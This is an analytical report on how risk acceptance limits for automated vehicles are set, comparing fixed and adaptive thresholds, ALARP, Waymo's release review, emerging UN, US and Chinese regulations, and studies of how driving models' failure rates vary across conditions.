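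With such a policy, a vehicle could lower d when it starts to rain to keep its crash rate level. But the threshold limits an average cost in the training environment, which may not correspond to crashes on the road. The policy may also stay within the limit while incurring most of the cost in a few rare situations. Because the vehicle behaves differently at each threshold, developers need evidence for all of them. Showing a crash rate below 10 per million km at 95% confidence takes 300,000 km without a crash for one setting, so testing ten settings separately would take 3 million km. Developers could reduce this distance by showing that behaviour changes smoothly between settings, but this can't be assumed for a neural network.

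### Declining a condition

The simplest adaptation is to stop using the policy where it performs badly. If the policy in the three-condition example were not used in work zones, its crash rate on the remaining roads would be 4.68 / 0.99 = 4.73 per million km, and it would crash less often than human drivers in both remaining conditions.

A developer can exclude work zones from a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) before release, but many appear overnight, so the vehicle still has to detect them while driving and respond. It can hand control to a person who is ready to take over, or bring itself to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop on the hard shoulder. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren accept that a vehicle will sometimes leave its ODD without predicting it, and count this as a residual risk that never disappears entirely.

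Handing over to a person can itself cause a crash. If the average work zone is 2 km long, a fleet that drives 100 million km encounters 500,000 of them. Handing over in work zones prevents 32 crashes, so it would cause more crashes than it prevents if more than one handover in about 15,600 caused a crash. If work zones averaged only 500 m, there would be four times as many handovers, and the break-even rate would be one crash in 62,500 handovers.

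Stopping can be riskier still, because a car standing in a motorway lane is a hazard to everyone behind it. A sudden snow shower could also make a whole fleet stop at the same time. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, therefore argue for a hierarchy of fallbacks for different failures. A car with one blocked camera might drive slowly to the next exit, while a car that had lost all its sensors would have to stop immediately. In some cases, it will be safest to continue slowly through the work zone even though the policy's crash rate there is above the limit, and a rule that always requires a vehicle to stop when it exceeds a limit would then increase the risk.

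### Who may loosen the limit

Critics worry that adjustable risk limits will be relaxed when that is convenient. A company earns more from a car that arrives on time, and engineers can relax a threshold that is adjustable during operation more easily than one written into an approval. Descriptions of adaptive systems do not always rule this out. For example, SINADRA is meant to help a vehicle "optimally balance residual risk and driving performance", which could mean either driving as fast as a fixed limit allows or accepting more risk when the gain in speed is large enough.

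Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, do not think that systems able to adapt their own goals should perform safety-related tasks in open and changing environments, because developers would also have to show that the new goals were appropriate. A conference abstract published by the German research network SafeTRANS describes the value judgements in dynamic risk management as a kind of artificial morality, which engineers must align with the values of individuals and society.

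More crash risk can seem right when a driverless car is taking people away from a wildfire, because staying would also put them in danger. If the limit applies to the total risk to everyone affected, the car can drive faster without anyone raising the limit. Emergencies are therefore a reason to define the limit broadly before release, but they give little support for letting the vehicle revise it on the road.

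An operating threshold can loosen at the wrong moment even when the target is fixed. In adaptive conformal inference, 200 predictions without a miss raise αₜ from 0.1 to 0.2. At ten predictions per second, 20 seconds without a miss on a clear road can shrink the circles just before the car reaches a work zone. Developers can prevent this by setting a minimum margin, or by letting the system become more cautious on its own but never less cautious than the approved setting. Both measures reduce the performance gain expected from adaptation.

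Adaptive behaviour is also harder to certify. Two identical cars may approach the same work zone with different margins because they met different traffic a minute earlier, so a test of one is weaker evidence about the other. When a method relies on a risk estimate, reviewers have to judge the estimate as well as the driving. Adler, who works on dynamic risk management at Fraunhofer, wrote in *Assuring safety of autonomous systems in dynamic environments* (2020) that it was still unclear how to certify that a system would always understand its situation well enough to manage all risks.

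Separating the component that plans from the component that checks can reduce the problem. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren describe a design in which a supervisor accepts or rejects each proposed trajectory according to the risk norm. Developers could then retrain the learned planner without changing the supervisor, and reviewers could concentrate on the supervisor's rules. But the supervisor needs reliable perception to apply those rules. If perception misses the road worker, the planner and the supervisor will both treat the lane as empty.

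## Acceptance by argument and several criteria

All the limits so far, fixed or adaptive, are numbers to compare with an estimate of risk. Another view is that acceptance should not depend on a number alone. Instead, the developers argue from several kinds of evidence that the system is safe enough to release, and someone judges the argument as a whole.

### Accepting options instead of risks

The view is older than automated driving. In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein and three co-authors argue that people accept options rather than risks as such. Each option combines some risk with benefits and costs, and which one people choose depends on what else is available.

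Suppose a robotaxi without a steering wheel comes to a 2 km work zone. At the invented policy's rate of 60 crashes per million km, driving through leads to 120 crashes per million trips. A 10 km detour on clear roads, at 4 crashes per million km, leads to only 40. But if the shortest detour is 40 km, it leads to 160 crashes, and driving through is safer. The crash rate in the work zone is the same in both cases, so no limit on that rate can select the safer route both times. If the detour is 25 km, it leads to 100 crashes and is slightly safer, but every passenger loses perhaps 20 minutes, so somebody has to judge whether the gain is worth the delay.

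Fischhoff and his co-authors examine three common ways of making such decisions: professional judgement, comparison with risks that people already live with, and formal analysis of costs and benefits. They find that none is sufficient alone. Positive risk balance, GAMAB and MEM all rely on comparison with existing risks, which is a poor guide if people put up with a risk only because they have no better option. Road crews in the example's work zones, for instance, never agreed to human drivers' rate of 28 crashes per million km.

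The weakness of this approach is that the result depends on who lists the options. A company that compares its policy only with human drivers, and never considers driving through work zones at 20 km/h, can make a poor option look like the best available.

### ALARP

The principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) makes comparing options a legal test. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explained its approach in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Its guideline limits are for one person's annual risk of death.

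| Yearly risk of death | HSE's position |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Between that level and 1 in a million | Tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

In the middle band, whoever creates the risk may leave out a further safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A measure whose burden only somewhat outweighs its benefit is therefore still compulsory. This test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a mine owner who had not shored up the side of an underground road.

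The following figures are invented. Automated cars expose each of 5,000 road workers to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 50,000, so one worker dies every ten years on average. A better sensor would halve the risk. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the sensor's benefit is £100,000 a year. If the regulator regards a cost of more than three times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, the company can refuse a sensor that costs £500,000 a year, but must fit it once the price falls to £300,000 a year. The company must therefore reduce risk further below the fixed ceiling as safety measures become cheaper.

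ALARP also combines the economic argument with part of the fairness argument. A company that applies these figures in every condition will keep adding measures until preventing one more death would cost more than £6 million in each. The marginal cost of preventing a death is then equal across conditions, which is the cheapest way to divide the risk, and more risk remains where safety is expensive. The ceiling limits how much of that risk can fall on one road worker. But even HSE's stricter ceiling, the one for the public, is ten times the risk that MEM usually allows a new technology to add, so it would prevent only extreme inequality.

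### Waymo's twelve criteria

The robotaxi operator Waymo assesses a release against a wider set of criteria. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo staff, describes the review, which covers one configuration of hardware and software for a specified deployment.

| Criterion | How reviewers assess it |
|---|---|
| System safety | Risk targets for each cause of a hazard; share of analyses completed |
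| Cybersecurity | Ratings of how easily an attack could succeed and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Tests for each requirement; a risk rating where a requirement has not passed |
| Collision avoidance testing | Minimum scores against a reference driver in conflicts that others start |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
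| Impeded progress | Target rates for improper stops, strandings and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | Minimum scores and target rates, plus a review of selected events |
| Vulnerable road users | Qualitative analysis of events with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Coverage of scenarios likely to cause serious injury; performance in them |
| Conservative severity estimates | Worst plausible outcome of each software bug; share of bugs resolved |
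| Risk management | Ratings of likelihood and severity; deadlines for resolving open issues |
| Field safety | Monitoring on the road, with the power to suspend the service |

Four criteria score the driving itself against numerical targets: collision avoidance, predicted collisions, impeded progress and traffic rules. Several others use numbers, such as the share of bugs resolved, to track whether the engineers have finished their work. Comparing predicted collisions with those of human drivers resembles positive risk balance, but a good result is not enough for release. Minimum scores for collision avoidance differ between groups of scenarios, so the review also contains something like condition-specific limits. Favarò and colleagues reject the choice between average outcomes and behaviour in single events because a reviewer needs both.

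They do not add the results into a total risk because, in their view, nobody can yet calculate one across such different sources of harm. For example, a software vulnerability has no stable frequency that a reviewer could add to a collision rate, because it depends on whether someone decides to exploit the vulnerability.

The company sets the targets before each review. The specialist in charge of each method recommends them, a steering committee of senior managers reviews them, and a Safety Board approves them. The specialists then report the results, the committee drafts a recommendation and the board decides. No criterion has formal priority over the others. A single failed indicator seldom determines the decision, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

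The board also decides how to deploy the release. It can prohibit driving in dense fog, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage or distribute the mileage unevenly among cities. Excluding a condition in which the policy drives badly lowers its crash rate. A cap on mileage limits the number of crashes before anyone notices a problem, but each car remains as dangerous to the road crews it passes.

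The way a company divides its mileage between cities changes the exposure shares. Suppose work zones make up 5% of the distance in a second city, and the rest is split between clear weather and rain in the usual ratio. The hypothetical policy would average about 7.5 crashes per million km there and 5.28 in the first city. The fleet would average 6.4 if the company divided the mileage equally and 5.5 if it drove nine-tenths of the distance in the first city, although the rate in work zones would be 60 in both cases.

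### Safety cases in the UN rules

The global rules that the UN forum approved in June 2026 take a similar approach for whole markets. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) explains that the rules have two versions with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. A parallel global technical regulation (GTR) also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Objections from more than a fifth of the contracting parties can still block Regulation No. 185, according to the United Nations notice.

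Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments* (2026). The safety management system is the manufacturer's organisation for controlling risk from development to use on the road, and auditors inspect it. In-service monitoring requires the manufacturer to investigate and report safety-relevant events after release.

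A safety case connects claims about safety to the evidence for them. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) lists what one should contain: a description of the vehicle and its operation, the safety analysis, test results, evidence of sound safety management, and an argument that all this is sufficient. A safety case for the invented policy might claim that the policy is safe in work zones because it recognises them and slows down. The developers would need evidence of how often it recognises work zones and what happens when it does not.

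HORIBA MIRA, a British engineering company, recommended safety cases over prescriptive approval because the technology was changing quickly and no standard method of assurance existed. The recitals to EU Regulation 2022/1426 make a related point, that manufacturers' documentation has to supplement the tests because automated driving is so complex.

The UN rules express their standard, a competent and careful human driver, in words. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft GTR, finds no quantitative performance requirements in it. One qualitative requirement is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Taken literally, this would exclude any learned policy that ever caused a crash. If authorities read it less strictly, they still have to decide how rare such crashes must be.

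### The call for objective tests

American law instead requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, as Sidley notes, so that a manufacturer can test a vehicle and certify it. In July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, announced plans for such standards for automated driving. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the agency will first ask for comments on which "behavioral competencies" a vehicle needs, with tests to measure them. Morrison wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies.

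The plan came after Waymo's cars had driven through construction zones at speed and repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Waymo had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after the construction zone failures. A review with twelve criteria evidently does not guarantee that a company finds or fixes a weakness in particular conditions before release. The construction zone weakness might have been exposed by a required test there.

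However, a test of competence is much weaker evidence than a crash rate. If work zones are 2 km long on average, the invented policy crashes in about one of every 8,300 that it enters. It would complete 50 test runs without a crash more than 99% of the time, even though its crash rate in work zones is more than twice that of human drivers. Such tests can identify a car that regularly ignores cones, but not one that fails rarely. Developers can also train a learned policy on the published test layouts, which may improve its score without improving its driving elsewhere. A regulator can reduce this problem by varying the layouts and keeping some secret.

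Objective standards also take time to write. Hunton (2026), another law firm, reports that NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million research consortium on 30 July to gather data for the first performance standards. Morrison hopes to finish the new requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, about six months before the consortium's three years end. Hunton advises companies to join so that they can help define the standards instead of waiting for NHTSA to impose them, which means developers can influence a pass mark as well as a safety case.

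NHTSA also relies on judgement. On the same day, it exempted the robotaxi maker Zoox from some requirements in eight vehicle standards, on the condition that the agency can authorise operations step by step as the technology matures. It is also preparing guidance on subjects including safety management systems.

China combines the two approaches. Its mandatory standard for systems at SAE levels 3 and 4, which the industry ministry announced in August 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must maintain safety assurance throughout the product's life and carry out simulation, field and road tests. Level 3 vehicles must also check whether the driver is ready to take over. The article gives no pass marks. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026),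 China's representative said at a UN session in January that the national rules were based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions.

### Who decides what is safe enough

Critics object that without a numerical threshold, the developer decides what is safe enough. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, raised this objection when NHTSA asked for comments on the draft GTR. It warned that a safety case without independent evaluation could become a documentation exercise in which the decision "rests solely with the manufacturer". It also asked how anyone would measure whether a system matches a competent and careful driver.

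The same objection applies to ALARP, because the company usually knows best what a measure would cost and has a reason to overstate that cost. A company may also tolerate more risk than the public would. In a representative survey by Consumer Reports in December 2024, 68% of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for conventional ones.

Supporters of acceptance by argument reply that outsiders can review the argument and that developers can commit to their criteria in advance. Under the draft GTR, as Sidley describes it, authorities assess the evidence and may demand audits, demonstrations or more tests. This protection is weaker in the United States, where NHTSA mostly acts after vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports therefore asks that NHTSA or independent experts check each safety case.

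Waymo's process has some of these safeguards. The company fixes its targets before each review, and the people who write its safety case do not develop or run the methods. But the writers, the reviewers and the Safety Board all work within the company, and Favarò and colleagues do not publish the targets. They want industry and regulators to agree first on what to measure and then on minimum benchmarks. Until that happens, an outsider cannot tell whether a target was demanding.

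Fixing targets in advance also achieves little if the board can outweigh a failure with good results elsewhere. The board could pass the invented policy because of its low average and treat work zones as a tolerable weakness. Yet requiring a system to pass every criterion would be too strict. If each of twelve independent tests wrongly fails a safe system 5% of the time, the system has a 46% chance of failing at least one. Developers could instead include a few fixed limits in the argument, such as a crash rate no higher than that of human drivers in any listed condition. They would state in advance that no other result can outweigh a failure to meet these limits, and leave the other criteria to judgement.

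Monitoring offers a further check if developers also commit to predictions. Suppose the safety case for the invented policy predicts 12 crashes per million km in work zones. After the fleet has driven 100,000 km there, reviewers would expect about one crash based on the prediction, but the true rate would produce about six. They could then reject the argument without agreeing on an acceptable rate. They would need to know the distance driven as well as the number of crashes, which is why Consumer Reports wants companies to report both. The check can correct later decisions, but it comes too late for the first release.

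## How much a learned policy's risk varies between conditions

The five positions lead to different verdicts only if a learned policy's risk varies enough between conditions, and the variation needed depends on how far the average lies below the limit. The invented policy averages 5.28 crashes per million km against a limit of 10, so it would pass both overall and in every condition if no condition were more than 1.9 times as dangerous as the average. Work zones are more than 11 times as dangerous, so the policy exceeds the limit there. If the limit in each condition is instead the human crash rate there, only variation relative to human drivers matters, so rain that doubled both crash rates would not change the verdict.

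Laboratory tests of real systems can change one condition at a time, but they often measure errors in planned paths instead of crashes. Road records include crashes but rarely the distance driven in each condition.

### One noise limit or several

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, tested whether one limit on camera noise suits every driving task. They used Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters and publicly available weights. It takes camera images and produces a 64-point path for the next 6.4 seconds, along with a sentence explaining the path, such as "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking ahead." Both researchers work for NVIDIA, which published the driving data.

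In *Lost in Fog* (2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj took 1,996 clips of real driving and altered the images in eight ways. They added random noise at four strengths, darkened or brightened the picture, and simulated light or dense fog. The noise strength, σ, is the standard deviation of the random error in each pixel, and they set it to 10, 30, 50 and 70. The paper reports results for all the clips together.

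The error is the average distance between the planned path and the path the recorded car took. On unaltered images it was 2.00 m. The researchers counted a noise level as safe if the average error stayed less than 15% above that value. The highest safe level for all clips together was 50. They then applied the same rule to each driving task.

| Driving task | Clips | Error on unaltered images | Highest safe σ | 95% confidence interval |
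|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edging right, as around an obstacle | 7 | 1.94 m | 30 | 30–70 |
| Keeping a lane | 213 | 1.31 m | 50 | 10–70 |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 m | 50 | 30–70 |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 m | 70 | 30–70 |
| Turning right | 40 | 3.11 m | 70 | 50–70 |
| Stop signals | 302 | 2.47 m | 70 | 50–70 |
| Intersections | 344 | 2.12 m | 70 | 50–70 |

Four of the six tasks with at least 30 clips stayed within the budget at the highest noise level. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a single limit of 50 is too strict for these four tasks. They also conclude that it may be too loose for edging around an obstacle, but that task had only seven clips, which they treat as a pilot.

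They attribute this more to a task's need for precision than to its complexity. A traffic light contrasts strongly with its surroundings and remains visible in a noisy image, so the model can still decide whether to stop. But it has to locate the lane boundary to within centimetres to edge around a parked car. The type of disturbance also matters. Fog raised the error most at stop signals and when passing, while heavy noise raised it most when edging right. A full specification might therefore need a separate limit for each combination of task and disturbance.

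### How firmly the noise limits differ

The difference between 50 and 70 is less certain than it looks in the table. All seven confidence intervals contain both values, so none rules out a single limit of 50, or of 70, for every task. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their clips, stop signals reached 70 in only 56% of the samples and intersections in 58%. Right turns reached it in 97.5%, but their error fell as noise increased, which the researchers attribute to the small number of clips.

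The limit for all clips together also depended on a small difference. For the 1,558 clips that fit one of the seven tasks, the average error at σ = 70 was 2.214 m, which exceeded the budget of 2.209 m by half a centimetre. Because the researchers tested no level between 50 and 70, this excess lowered the overall limit from 70 to 50. If the error had been within the budget, no task would have had a higher limit than the overall one.

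The true variation could also be larger than the measured variation. The tests stopped at a noise level of 70, so the four tasks that passed at this level may tolerate much more.

Setting the budget as a percentage also affects the comparison, because it allows more additional error in tasks where the model is already less accurate. The budget is 0.37 m at stop signals and 0.20 m for keeping a lane. *Lost in Fog* reports that the error at stop signals rose by up to 0.36 m, more than in any other task with enough clips. Stop signals therefore seem robust partly because their budget is larger. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the 15% budget reasonable but arbitrary. With budgets of 10% and 20%, the limits moved by at most one step and still differed between tasks, but these budgets are also percentages, so they don't test the effect of using a percentage.

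### How severe the errors are

To measure how far the model goes wrong once it fails, which a noise limit does not show, Priyadershi and Frtunikj compared the path planned from each altered clip with the path planned from the original. They combined the differences at all 64 points into one deviation. If they used the definition in *Lost in Fog*, a constant shift of 1 m counts as a deviation of 8 m, because the formula multiplies the shift by the square root of 64.

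The researchers analysed the 5,443 cases, 34% of the total, in which the alteration also changed the model's explanation. The average deviation was 21.8 m in these cases and 4.1 m in the others. A mixture of six bell curves fitted the data best, and they interpret the six curves as bands of severity.

| Band | Average deviation | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | 5.3 m | 35% |
| C1 | 16.0 m | 31% |
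| C2 | 29.4 m | 17% |
| C3 | 47.2 m | 11% |
| C4 | 76.0 m | 4% |
| C5 | 124.2 m | 1% |

Conditions with similar average deviations can differ in their share of severe cases, which are those in bands C4 and C5. The strongest noise led to an average deviation of 23.3 m and the brightened images to one of 21.0 m, but 7.5% of the cases with noise were severe, compared with 4.9% of those with brightened images.

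The clearest contrast is between stop signals and lane keeping. Stop signals have the higher noise limit, but 11.8% of their cases were severe, about four times the 2.9% for lane keeping. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore propose two numbers for each task, a noise limit and a share of severe failures.

These shares cover only cases where the explanation changed. The last column below, calculated from the published counts, covers all the altered clips but assumes that no severe deviation occurred where the explanation stayed the same.

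| Driving task | Explanation changed | Severe, if it changed | Severe, all altered clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a lane | 26% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 40% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Passing | 36% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Turning right | 28% | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| Stop signals | 25% | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Intersections | 36% | 8.8% | 3.1% |

Stop signals and lane keeping still differ almost fourfold. The researchers say that failures at signals and intersections are rare but large because the model switches between stopping and going, but the table fits only part of this explanation. The explanation changed more often at intersections than during lane keeping.

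The shares are also based on small counts, about 71 severe cases at stop signals and 13 when keeping a lane. Each clip appears eight times, and some clips are fragile under many disturbances, so the number of independent cases is even smaller.

The size of a deviation does not reliably show how dangerous it is. A car that wrongly stops at a green light may deviate from the correct path as much as one that runs a red light. A sideways shift of 1 m counts as a deviation of only 8 m, near the bottom of the scale, but in a work zone it could be enough to hit a road worker. The test also did not let the model react to the consequences of its own path, so the model could neither recover from an error nor make it worse.

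The study is good evidence that a single average can hide differences in how one model fails. It is weaker evidence that noise limits differ between tasks, and it does not show how much crash risk varies. The researchers tested only one model on one dataset. Their noise limit is an operating threshold, and they do not say how to derive an acceptable share of severe failures from a level of risk society would tolerate.

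### Crashes compared with other crashes

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) was an early attempt to find differences between conditions on real roads. It matched each of 548 Californian crashes involving automated vehicles with five crashes of human-driven vehicles at the same or a similar nearby location, and controlled for day of the week and time of day.

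| Circumstance | Odds ratio, automated to human-driven | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55–10.79 |
| Turning | 1.99 | 1.42–2.78 |
| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20–0.58 |

Abdel-Aty and Ding interpret the first two results as showing that automated vehicles face a higher risk at dawn or dusk and when turning. They suggest that changing light interferes with the sensors and that turning requires a better understanding of other road users.

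However, they compared crashes with other crashes, not with distance driven. An odds ratio above 1 means a circumstance accounts for a larger share of automated vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, which can happen even if automated vehicles are safer in that circumstance. In the three-condition example, 108 of the policy's 528 crashes happen in rain, compared with 162 of 1,000 for human drivers. The odds ratio is (108/420) / (162/838), or 1.33, although the policy crashes a third less often per km in rain. Rain accounts for a larger share of the policy's crashes only because its advantage over human drivers is even greater in clear weather.

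The result for dawn and dusk also depends heavily on the matching. Before matching, these hours accounted for 3.5% of crashes in the automated group and 4.9% in the human-driven one, the reverse of the matched result. The result for rain reverses too. Before matching, rain accounted for 11% of automated crashes and 5% of human-driven ones, but the matched odds ratio is well below 1. Part of the reason may be that the unmatched automated group included cars with driver assistance. But among crashes matched by time of day, much of the remaining variation in light probably comes from the season and from how each database records lighting.

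The data on automated vehicles also include crashes in which a person was driving the automated vehicle. In the full dataset, this was true of 72% of the cases in which an automated vehicle rear-ended a human-driven one. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024), Luis Ignacio Hojas of the Polytechnic University of Madrid criticized the statistical approach more broadly, saying that it blurs specific problems and does not describe the systems involved in detail.

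A later comparison appears to contradict the result for turning. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the crash descriptions in federal reports from all operators for 2021 to 2024. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of crashes in driverless operation than of human drivers' crashes. The driverless share was 23% to 46% of the human share, depending on which crashes Jang counted as serious enough to compare.

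The two findings can both be true, because Jang examined one type of turning crash and excluded supervised driving. Jang's result also depends on how well the language model recognised this type. As a check, Jang used the vehicles' recorded movements and counted every crash involving a left turn or U-turn as this type. The automated vehicles' share remained below the human share in the simple comparisons, but exceeded it after Jang weighted the human data to resemble the places where automated vehicles drive. Both studies compare shares of crashes, so neither shows whether automated vehicles crash more or less often per km when turning.

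### Waymo's crash rates by type and place

Calculating crash rates requires mileage data, which Waymo publishes. The most useful independent comparison is Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger's *Rise of the machines* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Because companies must report even trivial contacts to the federal government, the researchers judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes met this standard.

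Smart Cities Dive reports this as a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles (about 0.8 per million km), compared with 4.06 (about 2.5 per million km) for human drivers. The following table combines the study's results with ConsumerAffairs (2026) figures for single-vehicle crashes and Collision Repair Mag figures for cities.

| Crashes compared | Waymo's rate relative to human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
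| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 40% lower |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 85% lower |
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |

Waymo's advantage thus varies widely between types of crash. But a crash type is an outcome, not a condition that a car can detect in advance. Waymo's cars may rarely hit the vehicle ahead because they keep a good distance, whereas being hit from behind depends largely on the driver following them. Engineers can use these figures to find weaknesses, but a regulator could not use them to decide where the cars may drive.

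A city is a condition in this sense, since a company can choose whether to operate there. Waymo's crash rate relative to local human drivers was about 2.7 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo still passes a comparison with human drivers in San Francisco because its overall crash rate was about a third of the human rate. Its relative crash rate in a condition would have to be roughly three times its average before it failed the comparison.

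Austin appears to fail, but the data there cover only about 555,000 miles. At the combined human crash rate for all four cities, human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less could reverse the result.

In newer figures, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers over more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas, to the end of June 2026. Its safety website puts the reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries at 95%, or 55 fewer crashes. Human drivers would therefore have had about 58 such crashes, and Waymo had about three. The website also gives results for 11 crash types.

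Three crashes are too few to compare conditions. In Atlanta, for example, Waymo had no such crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance, according to a company statement in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time.

None of these figures separates rain from dry weather or work zones from other roads. They also reflect Waymo's whole operation, including its decisions about where to drive. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. A learned policy's risk could vary more in less familiar surroundings.

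### The recalls over school buses and work zones

Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026, over school buses and construction zones, show that a fleet with a very low average risk can still have serious weaknesses in particular conditions. In July 2026, Claims Journal reported that Jonathan Morrison of NHTSA had called on companies to stop their cars from interfering with first responders.

Such a weakness can have little effect on the average crash rate. Suppose that encounters with stopped school buses make up 0.1% of a fleet's distance and that the crash rate there is 20 times the rate elsewhere. The overall rate would be only about 2% higher than the rate elsewhere. The IIHS comparison provides no evidence about failures in freeway work zones because it excluded freeways, where Waymo did not operate during the study period.

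The recalls do not show how much crash risk varies between conditions. A car that passes a stopped school bus breaks an important rule but usually does not crash. Human drivers also pass stopped buses, and comparing them with Waymo's cars would require knowing how often each encountered one. Recalls are also more likely for failures that are easy to see and describe. A modest increase in crashes in rain could harm more people without being visible in any video.

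NHTSA usually orders recalls over specific dangerous behaviour, so it does not need a crash rate to act on such failures. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that the agency will keep handling individual incidents through recalls and enforcement, alongside its planned competency standards.

### Measuring the variation

The road evidence suggests that Waymo's risk relative to human drivers differs between places and that its cars have had weaknesses around school buses and work zones. Public data are not yet enough to tell whether Waymo's crash rate in work zones is twice its average or ten times as high.

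Even exact rates would show only whether the choice between a fixed and an adaptive threshold affects whether a particular system is accepted, not how much risk is acceptable.

To find out how much risk varies, researchers need the share of distance as well as the share of crashes in each condition:

rate in a condition / average rate = share of crashes / share of distance

For the invented policy in work zones, this ratio is 11.4% / 1%, or 11.4 times the average. An operator could publish both shares without revealing its total mileage. To compare the system with human drivers as well, researchers would need actual crash rates and an estimate of how far people drive in the same conditions.

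The federal crash reports cannot show how much risk varies between conditions because, as Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo point out, they lack measures of exposure such as miles travelled. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) cites the RAVE checklist for crash-rate studies, which requires crash and exposure data to match in geography, road type and operating conditions. An operator should be able to match the distance its own fleet drives using its logs, including distance in work zones if the cars record those zones reliably.

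The operator would have to fix the list of conditions before looking at the results and report each major software version separately. Deciding how many crashes or kilometres each condition needs is a further problem. For a model such as Alpamayo R1, researchers could repeat the noise tests in a simulator where the car follows its planned path and other road users react. They could then count collisions at each noise level and find out whether a failure at a stop signal is more dangerous than one in a narrow lane.

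## Whether the conditions that trigger failure can be listed

The same limit in every condition, condition-specific limits, and run-time rules that name conditions all need a list of circumstances in which the policy might fail, because nobody can set a limit for work zones, for example, without first thinking of them. An overall limit doesn't need this list. If a test fleet drives in the same mix of circumstances as the later service, every crash counts toward the average, whether or not anyone can say what caused it.

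The list of conditions can be useful without naming every cause of failure. Suppose the hypothetical policy misreads wet lane markings that reflect headlights, and nobody has noticed. The resulting crashes still count toward the crash rate in rain, so a limit on that rate also limits them. Triggers that occur under several of the listed conditions are harder to limit this way. If the policy misjudges trailers loaded with cars in clear weather, in rain and in work zones, the crashes will be spread over all three rates.

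### The four areas of ISO 21448

The table gives an invented example for each of the four areas into which ISO 21448 sorts scenarios.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A car cuts in with a large gap | A lane closure that the policy sometimes ignores |
| Unknown | An untried mix of rain and traffic that the policy would handle | A reflection that hides a barrier and that nobody has noticed |

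Analysis and testing move scenarios between these areas. When a test car almost hits the barrier, the reflection becomes a known hazard. If the developers then fix the policy or keep it off such roads, the scenario becomes known and not hazardous. Retraining can reverse this by making the policy fail in a scenario it used to handle.

According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), developers estimate how likely each known trigger is to lead to a hazard and compare the risk with the acceptance criteria. For unknown scenarios, they have to rely on statistical tests.

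They also have to allow for triggers that tend to occur in particular scenarios, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out. Suppose low sun affects 5% of the distance driven and dense traffic affects 20%. If the two were independent, they would coincide on 1% of the distance. But the sun is often low when people drive to work, so half of the distance driven in low sun might be in dense traffic, which is 2.5% of the total.

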